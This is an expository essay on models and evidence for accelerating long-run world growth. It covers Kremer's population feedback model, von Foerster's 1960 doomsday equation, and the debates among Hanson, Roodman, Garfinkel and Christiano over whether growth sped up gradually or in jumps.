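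*Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay on models of innovation, gives the example of an economy that starts with 100 ideas, where 1 percent of all pairs combine into a new idea. Testing the 4,950 pairs gives 49 new ideas. The resulting 149 ideas form 6,076 untested pairs, which give 61 more. After five rounds there are about 1.6 million untested pairs, and after six there are 153 million. If each test costs $1 million, the output of the United States in 2020, $21 trillion, would pay for 21 million tests. An economy of that size could therefore test every pair in the sixth round but not in the seventh.

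From then on, extra ideas make no difference, because the economy already has more pairs than it can test. Progress depends on how much people spend on testing. If they reinvest a fixed share of output and the share of pairs that work stays at 1 percent, growth becomes exponential. Growth would slow if good combinations became rarer, and could speed up again if they became easier to find.

Jones's model also produces steady growth, but for a different reason. Only the best combination for each purpose matters, and the best becomes harder to beat. The essay illustrates this with combinations whose quality follows a bell curve centred on zero. Beating a quality of 0 takes two tries on average, beating 1 takes about six, and beating 5 takes more than three million. But the number of possible combinations also grows very quickly, and in the model the two effects offset each other, which keeps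 growth steady.

This only works if inventors can rule out most combinations without testing them. The essay quotes the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who said that useless combinations never entered his mind. If every combination took real work to test, progress in Jones's model would slow down. People's ability to judge which ideas are worth trying may therefore matter more than how many ideas they have.

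### Is it the ideas or the people?

A long slow period followed by a rapid rise could come from either recombination or population growth. The pair model and Kremer's population model both have a growth exponent of 1, so they can produce curves of the same shape. Steel and colleagues point out that world output per person stayed low for most of the past 2,000 years and then rose sharply, which a larger population alone would not explain. But income per person also stays nearly flat in a Malthusian economy until technology outpaces population growth, so this evidence fits both accounts.

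Patents show that inventors combine existing technologies. Jones cites a study by Ufuk Akcigit, William Kerr and Tom Nicholas, who found that new combinations accounted for about half of American patents in the 1800s and more than three-quarters in recent decades. Over 80 percent of technologies ever developed still appear in new patents. These figures don't show that a shortage of technologies to combine was holding inventors back.

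Better evidence would come from cases where population and the stock of ideas moved separately, such as the regions that rising seas cut off. If these regions began with similar tools, a model based only on recombination would give them all the same expected pace, whatever their populations. In the example by Steel and colleagues, luck typically shifts the date of the explosion by only about 5 percent. The much larger gaps between the Old World, Australia and Tasmania therefore count against recombination as the only explanation, though differences in crops and animals could also explain some of them.

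The Black Death was the opposite case, killing perhaps a third or more of Europe's people in the mid-fourteenth century but leaving most of their tools and books. Invention should have slowed until the population recovered if its pace depends on the number of inventors, but continued much as before if it depends on the stock of ideas. Gutenberg's press appeared a century later, when Europe still had fewer people than before the plague. One invention can't settle the question, but comparing counts of inventions from before and after the plague would test it.

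Printing could provide another test, because it gave people access to more ideas without the population having to grow first. Researchers would need to compare the number of new techniques in cities of similar size with and without presses, and Dittmar's population figures don't include those counts.

The past century fits less well with the idea that recombination alone determines the speed of invention. The number of possible combinations has grown beyond anything people could search, yet income per person in the richest economies has grown at a fairly steady rate. That fits models in which effort limits growth. In Jones's equations, too, growth would fall towards zero if the number of researchers stopped rising, however many combinations remained untried.

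The limit could have been different in the Stone Age. Ten techniques make only 45 pairs, and a small band might have tried every promising pair within a few years. More people would then have helped mainly by keeping techniques from being forgotten until someone found a new one to combine with them.

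## Did world population grow faster as it became larger?

If more people produce more inventions, world population should have grown faster as it became larger, at least while better technology mainly led to more people. In a Malthusian economy, almost all the benefit of better technology takes the form of extra people, so the size of the population is a rough measure of technology. Population estimates also go back much further than estimates of income.

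Kremer treats the whole world as one population because techniques spread between countries. Belgium, for example, is rich although Belgians invented little of the technology they use. Fire, iron tools and the domestic dog had thousands of years to spread far from their origins.

### How more people lead to faster growth

Kremer starts with output. If the amount of land is fixed, total output is

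Y = A·P^α

A is technology and P is the number of people. The exponent α (alpha) is below 1 because each extra person working the same land adds less output than the one before. Average income is Y/P, or A·P^(α−1), so it rises as technology improves and falls as population grows.

Now suppose that the population grows whenever average income is above some minimum m, and shrinks whenever it is below. In the simplest version the population adjusts at once, so income is always m and

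P = (A/m)^(1/(1−α))

Here 1 − α is the share of output that goes to landowners. Kremer thinks a third would be a generous estimate, which makes the outer exponent 3. Doubling the level of technology then lets the same land support eight times as many people. If technology improves by 1 percent a year, the population grows by about 3 percent a year.

The last assumption is about ideas. Each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many others there are, and everyone can use the result. Twice as many people therefore improve technology twice as fast, and its growth rate is c·P, where c measures how inventive each person is. Putting the steps together gives

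growth rate of P = c·P/(1−α)

The population's growth rate is proportional to its size, so the growth exponent B is 1. For example, if 100 million people improve technology by 0.02 percent a year, their number grows by 0.06 percent a year. Once there are 200 million people, both rates have doubled. The first doubling of the population takes about 830 years and the next about 420.

This version assumes that φ, the returns to existing knowledge, is 1, but the result doesn't depend much on that. If φ is 0, meaning past inventions don't help with new ones, B is still about two-thirds and population growth still accelerates.

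A common objection is that India and China had huge populations but did not lead the world in invention when Kremer wrote. He accepts that poor people may have less chance to invent, so a country that gains people without gaining technology could become poorer and invent less. But if land's share of income is a third, extra people would reduce total invention only if each person's chance of inventing something rose faster than the cube of their income. Over thousands of years, population mostly grew because technology had improved, so the extra people did not make everyone poorer.

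### Does the model fit the past?

Kremer tested the model on estimates of world population for 37 periods from 1 million BCE to 1990. He compared the population at the start of each period with its average growth rate until the next estimate. The best-fitting line was

growth rate (% a year) = 0.524 × population (billions) − 0.002

The model predicts that the constant at the end is zero, and the estimate is too small to distinguish from zero. The line accounts for 92% of the variation in growth rates (R² = 0.92). The table uses the line without the constant.

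| Start of period | Population (millions) | Predicted growth (% a year) | Estimated growth (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5000 BCE | 5 | 0.003 | 0.034 |
| 1 CE | 170 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 1600 | 545 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| 1850 | 1,200 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| 2026 | 8,300 | 4.3 | about 1 |

The zero for 1600 reflects the Thirty Years' War in Europe and the fall of the Ming dynasty in China. The last row applies Kremer's line to the current population of around 8.3 billion (DeGeurin, 2026, *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*). The line predicts growth of 4.3 percent a year, which would double the population in 16 years. By Roodman's figures, growth had already fallen to about 1 percent by 2020, so the line now overestimates growth by a factor of about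 four.

The high R² depends heavily on recent data. Growth rates before 1700 were so close to zero that the line could be off by a factor of ten there without much affecting the fit. Kremer also ran the regression with more weight on longer periods, since the effects of plagues and wars average out over a thousand years but not over ten. The coefficient hardly changed, at 0.504, but R² fell to 0.62.

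When he used evenly spaced data instead, with ten periods of 200 years and one of 190, the coefficient rose to 1.11. This doesn't mean the effect was twice as strong. The regression compares the population at the start of a period with the average growth over the whole period, and in this model growth speeds up along the way. Between 1800 and 1990, for instance, the population rose from 900 million to 5.3 billion. The regression pairs the average growth of 0.94 percent a year with the initial 900 million, although the population was much larger for most of that time.

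The model does worse at predicting how long the population took to grow from one size to another. These predictions use the coefficient of 0.524 and Kremer's population figures.

| Increase in population | Dates | Time the model needs | Actual time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million to 170 million | 10,000 BCE to 1 CE | 47,000 years | 10,000 years |
| 170 million to 545 million | 1 to 1600 | 770 years | 1,600 years |
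| 545 million to 3 billion | 1600 to 1960 | 290 years | 360 years |

Early farming populations grew almost five times as fast as the model predicts, while population growth between Roman times and 1600 was only half the predicted rate. Kremer had the same problem with the regions that rising seas had separated. To match the Old World's population density in 1500, he needed a coefficient more than six times as large as the one from the regression.

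Still, the population growth rate rose over long periods. By Kremer's figures, it averaged less than 0.00073 percent a year from 200,000 to 10,000 BCE, 0.037 percent from 10,000 BCE to 1 CE, and 0.073 percent from 1 to 1600 CE. This is good evidence that growth accelerated long before the Industrial Revolution, but weaker evidence that the growth rate was proportional to population. There were 42 times as many people in 1 CE as in 10,000 BCE, yet the average growth rate only doubled between the last two periods.

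### Could ideas have done it without more people?

Even if the number of inventors made no difference, population could have followed the same curve if existing ideas led to new ones fast enough, as in the models of recombination. Kremer calculates that this would require a φ of about 4.

Kremer rejects a φ of 4 because of what happened in the twentieth century. At that value, each doubling of technology would make its growth rate eight times as high. Technology had roughly doubled since the Second World War, but its growth had not sped up anywhere near eightfold. Growth in income per person rose from 0.5 to 2 percent a year during the nineteenth century, but it certainly did not rise by as much again in the twentieth. Kremer concludes that φ can't be above 1.

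That is a strong argument about modern times, but Kremer admits it can't rule out that φ was high in the distant past and fell later. He finds this unlikely because modern inventors rely on earlier science more than past tinkerers did.

He also combines the long-run record with modern growth to estimate how much people and ideas each contribute. If technology grows by 2 percent a year while the population of the richest economies grows by 1 percent, the figures fit a φ of 0.4 and a λ of 1.2, where λ is the exponent on the number of researchers. On these estimates, existing knowledge helps inventors, but far too little to make progress accelerate by itself. Most of the acceleration comes from extra people, and a λ above 1 means each person invents more when there are more people. Estimates of B ranged from 0.9 to 1.4, depending on the weighting and on whether the data ended in 1960 or 1980.

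### The doomsday formula

Von Foerster and colleagues had found nearly the same relationship in 1960 without using economics. They were electrical engineers who wondered whether people were an exception to the usual pattern in biology. Fruit flies in a bottle multiply more slowly as it fills, because they compete for food. People can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might overcome natural dangers better and grow faster.

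They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, leaving out any that seemed to be copies of others. The formula that fitted best was

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. Since the exponent is almost 1, the population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until late 2026. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7 percent. The margin of error on the date was 5.5 years either way, which left plenty of room for von Foerster's birthday joke.

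The formula can't cover all of human history. Extended backwards, it puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began, a result the paper includes as a joke. Its forecasts, however, were surprisingly accurate for three decades.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
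| 2023 | 47 | 8.1 |

In 1962 the public health expert Harold Dorn predicted that the forecast would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability". Instead, the population was larger than the formula predicted for decades. Umpleby, who collected the responses to the paper, lists one from 1987 titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". According to Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026), the population began to fall behind the formula around 1993, halfway between the paper's publication and its predicted doomsday.

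But the formula's growth rates had been wrong long before then. In the 1960s the population grew by 2.0 percent a year, while the formula predicted 1.6 percent. By the 1980s it was growing by 1.8 percent a year, while the formula predicted 2.4 percent. The total stayed close to the curve only because earlier, faster growth had put the population above it, and slower growth took years to close the gap.

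After that the formula's predictions soon became absurd. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, notes that the formula had the population doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025. Demographers had pointed out in the 1960s that a population can't double in less time than a pregnancy takes.

As the date approached, the economist Javier Birchenall wrote a retrospective in *Science*, which had published the original paper. Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026) quotes him calling the equation's failure "a cautionary tale about the dangers of extrapolating from historically exceptional circumstances". The 1950s were exceptional because medicine, sanitation and better food had quickly reduced death rates in much of the world while birth rates were still high (Gibbs, *Scientists predicted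 doomsday for November 13, 2026*, 2026).

*Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (Rocha, 2026) objects that Birchenall took von Foerster's paper too seriously. Rocha, who knew von Foerster and discussed the paper with him, says it was a tongue-in-cheek way of urging people to limit population growth before resource shortages did. The historian Alan MacEachern is less sure. In *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* (2026), he describes how von Foerster, who had trained as a magician, defended the paper with a straight face and never wrote about population again.

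The paper does support part of Rocha's reading. It ends by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a way of controlling births as a thermostat controls heat, and calculates that a stable population would require roughly halving the birth rate. It mentions taxes on large families as a possible method. The world's birth rate has since fallen to slightly less than half its 1960 level without any worldwide system of control. The population biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children.

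### Why growth slowed

The slowdown came with the demographic transition. Death rates usually fall first, so the population grows unusually fast for a few decades. Then birth rates fall, and growth slows. Part of the rapid growth that made the doomsday formula look so accurate therefore came from the early stage of this transition, and the formula failed when birth rates later fell.

Kremer shows how a technological feedback loop could lead to this change. In his simple model, population adjusts at once to better technology, but real populations can't grow that quickly. If land's share of income is a third, population must grow about three times as fast as technology to keep average income from rising. World population has never grown by more than about 2.1 percent a year. So once technology improves by more than about 0.7 percent a year, population can't grow fast enough to offset the gains,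 and average income rises.

Higher income at first helps more children survive, but later it reduces births. When wages are higher, time spent on children means more lost income, especially for women, whose pay has risen relative to men's. Education raises those wages further. In Kremer's full model, population growth therefore rises with income up to a point and then declines, without any famine or environmental collapse.

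Population growth had been slowing for about two decades when Kremer published this, so the slowdown was already known. His model also doesn't predict when growth should start to slow. But the separate evidence he cites supports the model. Surveys had found that population growth rose with income in poor societies and that births fell as income rose in richer ones. The pattern has since spread. Nater (2026), in *Experts*, reports that two-thirds of people now live in countries where women average fewer than the 2.1 children needed to replace each generation. World population is still growing, partly because people live longer and partly because the large generations born earlier are now having children.

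Since the demographic transition, better technology has mainly made people richer, so the slowdown in population growth is poor evidence that technology slowed down. But the transition matters for the feedback loop, because in Kremer's model the extra people made invention speed up.

### One curve or several?

Kremer and von Foerster each fitted a single curve to past population data. Yakovenko (2025) used newer population estimates covering 10,000 BCE to 2023 in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* and found that the pattern had changed several times.

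Until about 3000 BCE, growth was close to exponential. From then until about 1700 it accelerated slightly. Yakovenko describes both periods with one equation:

growth rate = 1/T + N/C

N is the population, and T and C are constants. The first term doesn't depend on population. It dominates while N is small, so growth is almost exponential at first. The second term is Kremer's effect, which becomes more important as N rises. The two terms are equal when the population reaches 390 million, which happens in 1191 on Yakovenko's curve.

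Yakovenko's abstract gives T as 2,080 years, but the text of the paper uses 2,800. The second figure must be right, because C should equal T multiplied by 390 million, and the text gives C as 1.09 trillion. Using 2,800 produces that value, while 2,080 would give 0.81 trillion. A T of 2,800 years implies early growth of 0.036 percent a year, or a doubling about every 1,900 years.

If that curve had continued, there would be about 0.8 billion people today. Instead, growth suddenly became much faster around 1700 and then followed a hyperbolic curve that would reach infinity in 2030. By this account, an extra billion people raised the growth rate by about 0.09 percentage points before the change and 0.38 afterwards, roughly four times as much.

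That would be a serious problem for the idea that one feedback loop ran at constant strength from the Stone Age to 1960. Something other than the number of people must have made each person's contribution larger. Yakovenko suggests fossil fuels, because atmospheric carbon dioxide rose almost exactly in step with population from 1700 to 2000. Burning coal and oil helped feed more people, but a larger population also burns more fuel, so the match doesn't show that fuel started the acceleration.

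Kremer's tests suggest something similar, though less clearly. Using all his data, he found no significant break at 1800. He could find one when he left out the data after 1960, where the demographic transition could hide it. He thought people might have become more inventive around 1800, or that a group of related inventions had made one another easier.

The change may also have been less sudden than it looks in Yakovenko's curves. In Kremer's data, population grew by about 0.19 percent a year in the eleventh century and 0.25 percent in the sixteenth. Yakovenko's pre-1700 curve gives less than 0.1 percent for both. The Mongol invasions and the Black Death came between those centuries, and a smooth curve averages these setbacks with the periods of fast growth. Some of the acceleration after 1700 may therefore have begun centuries earlier, before disasters interrupted it.

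Yakovenko also expects world population to peak at 8.23 billion in 2030 and fall to 5.82 billion by 2062, while the United Nations expects a peak in the mid-2080s. His forecast is hard to believe. World population has already passed 8.23 billion according to United Nations figures, which run slightly higher than the World Bank figures he used. He predicts a steep fall because he chose a formula in which the population declines as quickly as it rose, and he did not separately project births and deaths.

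### How much of the early record is guesswork?

All these curves rely on population figures for times when nobody counted the world's people. Kremer's figures from 10,000 BCE to 1900 come mainly from an atlas that Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978. For dates after 200 BCE, they could use sources such as Roman and Chinese censuses. For earlier dates, they had only archaeology and comparisons with societies that anthropologists had studied.

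The economic historian Timothy Guinnane argued in 2023 that many of the atlas's numbers are little more than guesses. He also pointed out that McEvedy and Jones often inferred a region's population from what they believed about its economy. If they assumed that better technology had supported more people, their figures can't provide independent evidence that it did.

Kremer had anticipated part of this criticism, arguing that random errors would hide the relationship he was looking for, not create it. Suppose a population really grew from 100 million to 110 million and then to 121 million, 10 percent each time. If a historian wrongly puts the middle figure at 105 million, growth appears to be 5 percent and then about 15 percent. Underestimating a population makes its later growth look too fast, so such errors make small populations seem to grow faster than they did.

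Kremer also considered errors that all lean the same way, which are more dangerous. He thought McEvedy and Jones pictured population as jumping after a great invention, such as farming, and then levelling off. Filling gaps in the data with that pattern, or with steady exponential growth, would not have produced a growth rate that rose in proportion to population. He also got positive coefficients, ranging from 0.50 to 0.82, from three other sets of estimates. That is only modestly reassuring, because those estimates relied on much the same thin evidence.

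Arithmetic gives a better reason to trust the broad pattern. If the population had grown by even 0.1 percent a year from 10,000 BCE to 1 CE, it would have increased about 22,000-fold. To reach 170 million by 1 CE, it would have had to start below 8,000, which is too few for people who had already settled several continents, so average growth must have been lower. Even if the estimate of 4 million for 10,000 BCE is wrong by a factor of four in either direction, growth over the next ten thousand years averaged between 0.02 and 0.05 percent a year, far below the 2 percent of the 1960s.

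The same arithmetic can't settle how growth changed in between, because estimates of early populations differ too much. Kremer's figures put the population at 14 million in 3000 BCE, while Yakovenko's curve, fitted to newer estimates, puts it at about 49 million. In Kremer's data, the population grew roughly ten times as fast between 5000 and 3000 BCE as in the five thousand years before, which looks like strong acceleration among early farmers. On Yakovenko's curve, the growth rate hardly changed between those two periods.

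## Did economic growth rise steadily or in a few jumps?

Population is a poor measure of technology after the demographic transition, so economists who want one series running from the Stone Age to the present use world output. By Roodman's figures, world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, whereas its earliest doublings probably took thousands of years. Researchers agree that growth sped up enormously overall, but they disagree about the path. A single feedback loop of constant strength should have made the growth rate rise more or less continuously, apart from random ups and downs. It would not by itself explain a growth rate that held steady for long periods and rose only in a few jumps.

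### How De Long estimated a million years of output

Much of this research starts from *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (De Long 1998), which multiplies Kremer's population figures by estimates of income per person. For 1820 onwards, De Long takes incomes from the economic historian Angus Maddison. De Long found that between 1820 and the Second World War, each extra percentage point of yearly population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person, in 1990 dollars. He assumed that the same relationship held for the previous million years and used it to estimate earlier incomes from population growth.

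For example, Kremer's figures have the population growing by about 0.13 percent a year in the centuries around 1000. De Long's formula assigns an income of about $340 per person to a population that isn't growing. Growth of 0.13 percent adds $154, so he puts income per person in the year 1000 at $494. All his output figures before 1820 therefore come from the population series, which he uses both to count people and to guess their incomes.

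De Long's method can make gaps in knowledge look like economic events. Kremer's estimate of world population stays at exactly 360 million from 1200 to 1300, and De Long's formula turns that lack of growth into a 14 percent fall in world output. De Long also published a version that holds income constant before 1500, in which output doesn't fall.

Roodman objects that the relationship comes from a time when people were escaping the Malthusian economy, so it may not apply to people still living in one. Maddison's later estimates also contradict it. In them, income per person falls slightly between 1 and 1000 CE, from $467 to $453, while in De Long's it rises from $404 to $494.

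De Long also multiplies the growth in income since 1800 by four in his preferred series, to allow for new kinds of goods. He estimates that about three-quarters of modern spending is on goods that did not exist in 1800. The adjustment adds about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth after 1800 and nothing before, which makes the acceleration look larger. Roodman leaves it out of his own series because goods also became better and more varied before 1800.

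But Roodman's series has the same weakness in early periods. For 10,000 BCE, he takes Kremer's population of 4 million and assumes an income of $400 per person a year, Maddison's figure for bare subsistence. In De Long's series, the population grew 106-fold between 10,000 BCE and 1500, while income per person rose by only about half. Output figures add almost nothing to population figures for the farming era, though they add a lot for the past two centuries.

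### Hanson's eras of steady growth

Hanson describes history as a series of eras, each with its own constant growth rate. In the simplest version, world output is the sum of several exponential curves. While one curve is much larger than the others, the total grows at a steady rate. A faster curve that starts out tiny eventually overtakes it, and growth speeds up. Another version uses only three curves but lets some transitions between eras be more gradual than others.

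| Era | Doubling time with four curves | Largest from | Doubling time with three curves | Largest from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 230,000 years | 2 million BCE | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| No obvious name | 58 years | 1730 | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The sum of the four curves misses the data by 1.8 percent on average, compared with 10 percent for the best hyperbolic curve. But it needs eight numbers, a size and a doubling time for each curve, while a hyperbolic curve needs only about three. Hanson can't say what the era with the 58-year doubling time was. It seems to appear because the change to industry was too gradual for a simple sum of curves to describe.

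The three-curve version avoids that problem, but it implies that the world economy should now be moving towards doubling every 6.3 years, or growing by about 11 percent a year. Output took 19 years to double after 2000, which shows no sign of such a change.

The doubling time for foraging rests on very little evidence. Hanson starts with about 10,000 people two million years ago, and growth from there to 4 million by 10,000 BCE requires an average doubling time of 230,000 years, whatever happened in between. The starting figure comes from genetic evidence about how many people left descendants alive today, and Roodman points out that this is not the number of people living then. Hanson's only other figure before 10,000 BCE is half a million people around 750,000 BCE. Roodman found that the assumptions behind that estimate multiply out to 9.65 million, and Kenneth Weiss, who made the estimate,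 was quick to assume that he had made an error. In *Testing My Growth Model*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson accepts that the data on foragers and early farmers are poor, and proposes testing his idea by checking whether foragers' abilities grew at a smooth rate. The long plateau in handaxes doesn't look promising for his idea.

Roodman's main complaint is that a sum of curves doesn't explain why a new era begins. Taken literally, the sum implies that industry already existed two million years ago but was too small to notice. In 1500, a curve that doubles every 15 years and becomes the largest in 1903 would have equaled the output of a few dozen people.

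Hanson offers a more plausible explanation, that a faster kind of growth becomes possible only once the economy reaches a certain size or level of technology. He suggests that industrial growth may have begun with science, since the number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since 1750, roughly the doubling time of the industrial economy. But Bornmann and Mutz's count of cited works grew much more slowly before the twentieth century, so the match may be a coincidence.

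### Roodman's single process with random shocks

Roodman fits one equation to the whole period from 10,000 BCE to 2019:

dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y)·dt + σ·√(Y·Y^(1+B))·dW

Y is world output, and s·Y^(1+B) is the feedback from Roodman's simpler formula, g = s·y^B. The δ term allows for a fixed percentage loss each year, for instance as buildings wear out. In the last term, dW is a random shock at every instant and σ sets its size. The shocks have lasting effects because a larger economy grows faster. For example, if somebody happens to invent the wheel a thousand years early, later inventions come earlier too.

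To see what the equation implies, Roodman simulated thousands of alternative histories, all starting with the output of 10,000 BCE. In one of the 20 he plots, output heads for infinity by 3000 BCE, while in others it still hasn't by 5000 CE. Actual history mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations.

The growth exponent B comes out well above zero whichever data he uses.

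| Data | Estimate of B |
|---|---|
| From 10,000 BCE, with one figure per decade after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 |
| From 10,000 BCE, with one figure per year after 1950 | 0.43 |
| From 1 million BCE, with one figure per decade after 1950 | 0.63 |
| Preferred data, with early output up to 2.7 times lower | 0.49 |
| Preferred data, with early output up to 2.7 times higher | 0.62 |

All these estimates include the past two centuries, when growth certainly rose. To check whether the Industrial Revolution continued an older pattern, Roodman fitted the equation only to data up to 1700 and simulated later output. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 percent of the simulations. He did the same for 1870 and 1913, each time using all the earlier data, and both values were above the 90th percentile. If the equation were right, three values in a row would be that high only about once in a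 thousand tries. Roodman concludes that growth in the nineteenth century departed from the earlier pattern.

The equation fits the whole million years even less well. When Roodman starts it in 1 million BCE, it implies a 98 percent chance that output would never have taken off. He thinks it more likely that the equation leaves out too much than that human success was a fluke. For example, it omits the arrival of language, which would have changed how ideas spread.

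A sudden takeoff doesn't rule out feedback, however. Roodman also built a model without random shocks, in which technology, capital, population and skills all help one another grow but also wear out. He ran it twice, with starting levels of technology, capital and skills that differed by about 0.3 percent. The economy that started lower shrank away, while the one that started higher, at levels he had picked so that takeoff would come around 1800, barely changed for thousands of years and then exploded, even though the rules stayed the same throughout.

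### Was growth already speeding up before 1700?

Both a long-running feedback loop and a one-off industrial transition predict faster growth after 1700, so we need earlier data to tell them apart. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel uses population figures from 10,000 BCE to 1700 to estimate that B was between about −0.2 and 0.5. The population grew about 150-fold over that time, so the data are compatible with anything from a fall of almost two-thirds in the growth rate (B = −0.2) to a twelvefold rise (B = 0.5).

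Garfinkel also notes that a single jump in growth can produce an estimate of B above zero. If a population didn't grow before 1700 and then grew by a steady 2 percent a year, the same calculation would still give a B above zero. Estimates that include the Industrial Revolution, such as Kremer's and Roodman's, therefore can't show that growth was accelerating before it.

When Garfinkel gives long periods more weight, B comes out above zero for most of the years before 1700. But this result depends mainly on the slow growth between 10,000 and 5000 BCE and disappears without that period. Kremer's population figures show why.

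| Period | Population at start and end (millions) | Average growth (% a year) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 5000 BCE | 4 to 5 | 0.004 | 15,500 years |
| 5000 BCE to 1 CE | 5 to 170 | 0.071 | 980 years |
| 1 to 1500 | 170 to 425 | 0.061 | 1,140 years |
| 1500 to 1700 | 425 to 610 | 0.18 | 380 years |
| 1700 to 1800 | 610 to 900 | 0.39 | 180 years |

In these figures, growth jumps once, after 5000 BCE, and doesn't speed up again for six thousand years. That looks much more like Hanson's farming era than like continuous acceleration. But this pattern depends on an uncertain estimate of 5 million people in 5000 BCE. De Long mentions that Blaxter put the population then about eight times higher. With 40 million people, growth would have been 0.046 percent a year before 5000 BCE and 0.029 percent between then and 1 CE, so the jump would disappear and growth would double after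 1 CE.

#### Counting people by radiocarbon dates

Garfinkel looked for evidence that doesn't depend on such guesses. Archaeologists have radiocarbon-dated many bones, pieces of charcoal and other remains. More people should leave more remains, so researchers use the number of dated finds from each period to estimate how a region's population changed. They adjust for older material having had longer to decay.

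Most of the population curves Garfinkel examined show a surge within a few thousand years, followed by a plateau or decline. The researchers often link the surge to the start of intensive farming. During the surges, population grew about as fast as the world's population is usually estimated to have grown between 1 and 1500 CE, so the later rate was not new.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who debated the findings with Garfinkel, doubts that the dates can measure population when people are also changing how they live and what they leave behind. Researchers may also have identified the start of "intensive" farming by looking for when the population took off, in which case intensive farming can't explain the takeoff. Garfinkel says he doesn't know whether they did. He worked from published graphs, not the underlying data, and thinks there is about a one in three chance that the method is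 of no use for this question.

Even if the surges are real, they came at different times in different regions, so world population growth could have sped up smoothly while each region grew in bursts. In the same way, a city's population can rise smoothly although each family grows by one baby at a time.

#### Christiano's arithmetic

Christiano argues that the growth rate must have risen at some point during the farming era. If output grew fivefold between the years 1 and 1700, and had grown at the same rate for the previous 10,000 years, it would have increased over that earlier period by a factor of 5^(10,000/1,700), or about 13,000. In De Long's series, it grew only 50-fold. Nobody knows the true figure, but De Long's estimate is very unlikely to be off by that much.

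The argument depends on where the later period ends, as Christiano recognizes. If it ends in 1500, and output only doubled between 1 and 1500 because historians have underestimated the population of 1 CE, the same calculation gives about 100-fold growth over the previous 10,000 years. That is only twice De Long's figure and easily within the likely error. So Christiano's arithmetic is convincing evidence that growth had risen by 1700, but not that it rose before 1500. He provisionally accepts Garfinkel's view that the data from 1 to 1500 are too unreliable to settle whether it did.

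Christiano still thinks gradual acceleration is the better starting assumption. He would measure history in doublings of output instead of years, because in a feedback model the next speed-up tends to come after another doubling or so. By De Long's preferred figures, output doubled about seven times between 10,000 BCE and 1500 and more than nine times between 1500 and 2000. Measured in doublings, the farming era is less than half the evidence since 10,000 BCE, and the growth rate rose strongly during the rest. Garfinkel replies that a transition lasting a few centuries would have produced the same rise after 1500. He also thinks much of the early population growth in that period came from maize and potatoes, whose arrival in the Old World after Columbus was a one-off event.

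Much of the evidence counts against Kremer's B of 1, but Roodman argues in his reply to Garfinkel that it matters more whether B is above 0, since growth would then still accelerate. Garfinkel agrees. He had concentrated on the difference between 0 and 1 partly because the radiocarbon curves are too rough to detect a smaller one.

The pre-1700 data therefore give good reason to reject Kremer's exact formula, but they neither establish nor rule out a weaker feedback.

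### When did growth begin in England?

English records are good enough to track productivity directly instead of inferring it from population size. Wages alone would be misleading, because they can rise without any new technology. After the Black Death, there were fewer workers for the same amount of land, so each produced and earned more. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) therefore uses data from 1250 to 1870 to separate the effect of population on wages from the effect of productivity.

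Bouscasse and colleagues find no productivity growth before 1600. They estimate that productivity grew by about 2 percent per decade from 1600 to 1800 and by 5 percent per decade from 1810 to 1860. Productivity doubles in about 350 years at the first rate and in about 140 years at the second.

The published paper and two drafts all have productivity growth beginning in 1600 and speeding up around the Industrial Revolution, but their estimates of the growth rate differ. Marginal Revolution's *When Did Growth Begin?* (2021) quotes a draft that put growth at 4 percent per decade between 1600 and 1810, which would have more than doubled productivity. The published figure implies that productivity rose by only about half. In another draft, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2023) estimated 3 percent per decade until 1760 and 6 percent after 1770.

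Growth in total output rose by more than productivity growth did. Bouscasse and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the falling importance of land. Doubling the number of workers on a field doesn't double the harvest, but a mill owner with more workers can build another mill. As people moved from farming to industry, population growth therefore held back output per person less. This means economic growth can accelerate more than technology does.

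A University of Cambridge project on English and Welsh occupations, cited in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered* (Naudé, 2026), also points to an early start. It found that the main shift of workers from farming to manufacturing came between 1600 and 1700, not between 1750 and 1850 as historians had long assumed. Naudé dates the start of the Industrial Revolution to about 1700 by finding the level of world output above which the yearly figures best fit a standard statistical curve. This is much weaker evidence, because the curve describes how many years had each level of output and doesn't test whether growth had changed.

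A simple feedback model, in which growth depends only on the level of productivity, fits poorly with 350 years of stagnation followed by two centuries of growth. If English productivity was the same in 1590 as in 1250, the model would give the same growth rate in both years, so it can't explain why growth began.

Two possibilities soften the conflict. First, growth before 1600 may have been too slow to detect. At 0.02 percent a year, roughly what Kremer's model implies for the medieval world, productivity would have risen by only 7 percent in 350 years. Second, England learned from other countries, so the stock of ideas available to its inventors could have grown even while its own productivity did not. But even then, growth would have risen tenfold around 1600, from 0.02 to 0.2 percent a year, and under Kremer's formula no plausible increase in Europe's knowledge or population over a few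 decades explains that.

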